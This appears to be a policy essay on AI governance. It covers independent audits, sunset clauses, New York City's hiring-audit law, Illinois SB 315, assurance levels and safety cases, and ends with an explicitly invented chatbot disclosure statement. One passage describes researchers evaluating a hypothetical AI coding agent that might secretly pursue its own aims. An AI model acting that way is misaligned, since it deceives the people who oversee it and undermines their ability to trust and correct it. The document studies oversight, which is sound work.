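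AI safety frameworks already tie safety measures to evidence, as Anthropic's did with Claude Opus 4. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to describe their risk thresholds (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, 2026). Such rules fail if a company can relax a threshold when a model approaches it, or if nothing happens when a model crosses it.

A rule should also state what happens if the result is inconclusive, which is the most likely outcome when the danger is rare. If three beaches go a summer without nets and have no shark bites, supporters and opponents of the nets can both claim the result supports them unless they agreed beforehand how to interpret it.

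### Independent testing and access

A good test result is worth much more when a bad measure would probably have failed. Suppose someone thinks a filter is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. The company's own team would pass 95 percent of adequate filters but also 80 percent of inadequate ones, because it tries attacks it already knows. After a pass, the chance that the filter is adequate is:

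*(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54*

An outside team that also passed 95 percent of adequate filters but only 20 percent of inadequate ones would raise the chance that a filter that passes is adequate to 83 percent. These numbers are invented, but airport screeners did worse when an outside contractor repeated the tests that TSA's local staff had run.

Independent auditors need access to more than the finished product, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the company left out bad results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of leading AI companies should be able to examine training records, governance records and the internal workings of models, and to interview staff. Companies could protect their secrets by showing the most sensitive material on site to a few auditors under strict confidentiality agreements.

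Even with good access, an auditor that depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, which can undermine the rule. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and requiring waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for other ways of paying auditors.

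### An end date that evidence can extend

A safety measure with an end date, often called a sunset clause, lapses unless someone makes the case for keeping it. An official who lets a measure lapse is less exposed to blame than one who abolishes it.

Congress tried a weaker version of a renewal rule when it withheld part of TSA's budget until the agency reported its evidence for behaviour detection. But a report is easier to produce than good evidence, and almost none of the sources TSA eventually supplied contained good evidence. A renewal rule should therefore specify what kind of evidence is good enough and have someone outside the agency judge it.

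A rule that demands the wrong kind of evidence could also end a good measure. A count of hijackings could never justify renewing a requirement for hardened cockpit doors, but physical tests and a break-even analysis could. A company that would profit from dropping a safeguard could let it expire by not collecting the evidence. In such cases the safeguard should stay until it has been tested independently.

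For AI, it may be better to put the end date on the test result. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that each finding list the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review.

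### Publishing results with their uncertainty

When officials publish their figures, outsiders can check their claims and compare measures. Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that giving a numerical range reduces trust in the source only slightly, so officials have no good reason to publish only a single reassuring figure.

This rule fails when nobody can find the results, when only the favorable ones are published, or when missing data make the results look more certain than they are. All three problems arose under a New York City law on hiring software, which also shows how a required audit can itself give false assurance.

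### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to score or select applicants must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares how people of different sexes, races and ethnicities fare. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female ones. The impact ratio for women is:

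*0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8*

American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no passing score. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law imposes no duty when an audit finds a disparity. An employer cannot use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old, but any new audit allows another year of use, whatever the result.

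Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the employers may not have been hiring in the city, but the rates were similar among those that were. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of the employers had open jobs there, and the researchers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices among them.

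These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same tool and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, because one gives the tool's scores more weight. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

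Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost far more. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96 percent of the 386 impact ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have posted nothing.

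Missing data can hide a disparity even in a published audit. Suppose that, in the example above, another 40 applicants did not state their sex and none of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the tool selected 40 of 140 women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.57. Readers can see that this worst case is possible only if the audit reports how many applicants did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that the impact ratios of many of the tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

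Finding 116 audits took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public collection of them. Some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, erasing the record needed to track changes.

Auditors lacked information as well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues say that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system or training data.

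The city's enforcement did little to correct these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years. The auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

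National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the agency relied on complaints and received very few. The agency had not checked whether its system was catching them, so the low number did not show that employers were complying.

There is some evidence that the law gave false assurance. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage saying companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law never required. Nobody seems to have measured whether applicants believed this. Some employers stopped using the tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Whether that reduced discrimination depends on whether the people who replaced the tools chose more fairly.

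Enforcement may improve. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reported in November that the city planned to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450 and had created a 36-person research and analytics division. The agency's $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash in September 2026 showed that it could win large sums, though that case was about delivery workers' pay.

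### Auditing the largest AI developers

The new proposals and laws for AI developers avoid some of New York's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information and examine the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

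Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. A company that advertises an "independent audit" without giving the level may therefore lead customers to expect checks that nobody can currently do.

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance.

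| Instrument | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor sees | What follows from a bad finding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer | Data on how applicants fared; often no direct access to the vendor's system | Employer posts a summary but need not change the tool | In force since July 2023 |
| AI Assurance Levels | Company, within limits on shopping for a lenient auditor | More private information at higher levels | Board and executives get the full report, and regulators do in some cases | Proposal |
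| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Developer publishes a redacted report and sends it to state officials | Signed; audits start in 2028 |

Illinois auditors get much better access than New York auditors. Wilson Sonsini notes that developers may impose confidentiality rules but must provide unredacted versions of the documents they publish. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the version of the bill that lawmakers advanced also barred auditors from having any financial interest in the developer beyond their fee, which could not depend on the result. An auditor may still be lenient in the hope that the developer will hire it again.

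The auditor must explain each way the developer fell short and recommend improvements. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Because $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of annual revenue for any developer the law covers, the embarrassment of a bad report may matter more than a single fine. The audit procedure that Levi and colleagues describe does not require a developer to withdraw a model while it fixes the fault.

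The bigger weakness is that the audit checks whether a developer followed a safety framework it wrote itself. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, but the developer chooses most of the thresholds and tests, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company followed a framework whose tests would miss the danger. TechNet, an industry group, made a related complaint in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, objecting that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms were already able to do the work, which doesn't address the lack of standards.

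One provision of the law does encourage auditors to ask what difference a model makes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* doesn't count the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, unless the other source is also a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a library or website to show that its model adds little danger, but it can't justify a weak filter by showing that a rival's is weaker.

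California's approach, a registry of auditors, could help customers find out who does this work. It would improve audits only if someone checked the auditors' competence and could remove careless firms. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies.

An outside evaluator who works inside a company could see decisions as staff make them, rather than reading the records a year later. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments are voluntary, like the outside auditors in the White House accord, so their value depends on the terms. Evaluators could add a good deal of protection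 if they see the same evidence as the executives and can warn a regulator when executives ignore it, but they would add little if the company picks them, keeps them out of release meetings and can dismiss them after a bad finding.

### How a safety case is built

Audits check claims a company has already made. A safety case is meant to set out those claims, and the reasons for believing them, so that others can challenge them. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. According to Feakins and colleagues, a safety case should rest on risk management that begins early in a system's development. Engineers identify what could go wrong, estimate the risks, decide what level is acceptable, introduce controls and keep monitoring them until the system goes out of use.

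The developer of a chatbot might claim that releasing it will not noticeably help novices make biological weapons. It could support this with narrower claims, such as that a filter blocks most dangerous requests and that staff repair new jailbreaks within a day. The evidence for the claim about the filter might be a test in which it blocked 1,980 of 2,000 requests. The developer then needs an argument connecting the evidence to the claim, such as a reason to think the test requests resemble those a real attacker would send. If they don't, the 99 percent block rate is weak evidence of safety.

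Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument to connect the two.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can enter at every stage, and a fixed release date makes it worse. The team usually starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for support. It also chooses the tests, and may treat a bad result as a flaw in the test while accepting a good one without question. Reviewers then see a tidy argument but not the results the team discarded.

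The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. In their view, much work on AI safety cases is open to this objection because it focuses on the decision to release a finished model. They compare this with aviation, where safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout an aircraft's design, and test flights are only one part of the case.

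OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases before training runs would answer part of this criticism, because it would make developers think about dangers while they could still change the design. A case written that early cannot include tests of the finished model, so it has to rely on predictions of what training will produce and on planned controls in case those predictions are wrong. The safety case would restrain a developer only if someone outside the company could reject it.

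In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a good safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system, because staff work under time pressure and AI tools can now write documents that seem coherent. The paper builds on Assurance 2.0, a method in which the team sets out the case for and against its claim, then states any remaining doubts.

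Barrett and colleagues also propose that the decision-maker write a statement defending their own understanding of the safety case. They would have to show that they can explain the case, reason from it, predict what follows, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The managers of the space shuttle Columbia's last flight heard little of their engineers' doubts and might have struggled to write such a statement.

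The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to use an AI coding agent that might secretly pursue its own aims. Working through the analysis led them to change both the system's design and the decision. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not give them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests would detect a manager who had only learned the right phrases.

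### A model disclosure statement

The short public statement below applies all five rules to one safeguard, a companion chatbot's suggestion to take a break after an hour of conversation. The chatbot and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot, and to reassure users' families |
| Independent test | A university team chosen by the regulator ran a 12-week trial with full access to usage records |
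| Measured protection | 5.4% of 10,000 users with the prompt became dependent, by a definition the team fixed beforehand, against 6.0% of 10,000 without it. The difference is 0.6 percentage points (95% range: 1.24 fewer to 0.04 more) |
| Measured reassurance | 41% of 1,000 parents who read an honest description of the prompt and the trial were very worried about the chatbot, against 48% of 1,000 who did not read it (95% range for the difference: 3 to 11 points) |
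| Cost | $400,000 a year from the safety budget to run the prompt; $200,000 from the communications budget to tell families about it |
| What is unknown | Whether the prompt works for teenagers, since the trial included only adults; whether the effect lasts; whether users simply move to another chatbot |
| What would end it | The prompt ends on 31 December 2027 unless a second independent trial, with 80,000 users, finds a reduction whose 95% range excludes zero. If it ends, the $400,000 goes to another measure against dependence |

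The range for protection comes from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

*0.006 ± 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 10,000 + 0.054 × 0.946 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.006 ± 0.0064*

The prompt prevents an estimated 6,000 cases of dependence among a million users, at about $67 each, but it may prevent none. An advertisement could truthfully say that the prompt "cut dependence by 10 percent" without telling readers that it may have no effect. The second trial has four times as many users, which halves the margin of error to about 0.3 percentage points. If the real reduction is 0.6 points, the trial will very probably detect it.

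The reassurance figure needs care because parents of teenagers are reassured by a trial of adults. The description they read should prominently note that the trial was of adults, and the second trial should include teenagers if the researchers can do this ethically. Keeping the prompt until then is reasonable, since it costs little and probably helps. But the company may earn most from its heaviest users, so it could profit from letting the prompt lapse. Committing the $400,000 to another measure reduces that incentive, and having the regulator choose the testers makes it harder for the company to arrange a failed test.
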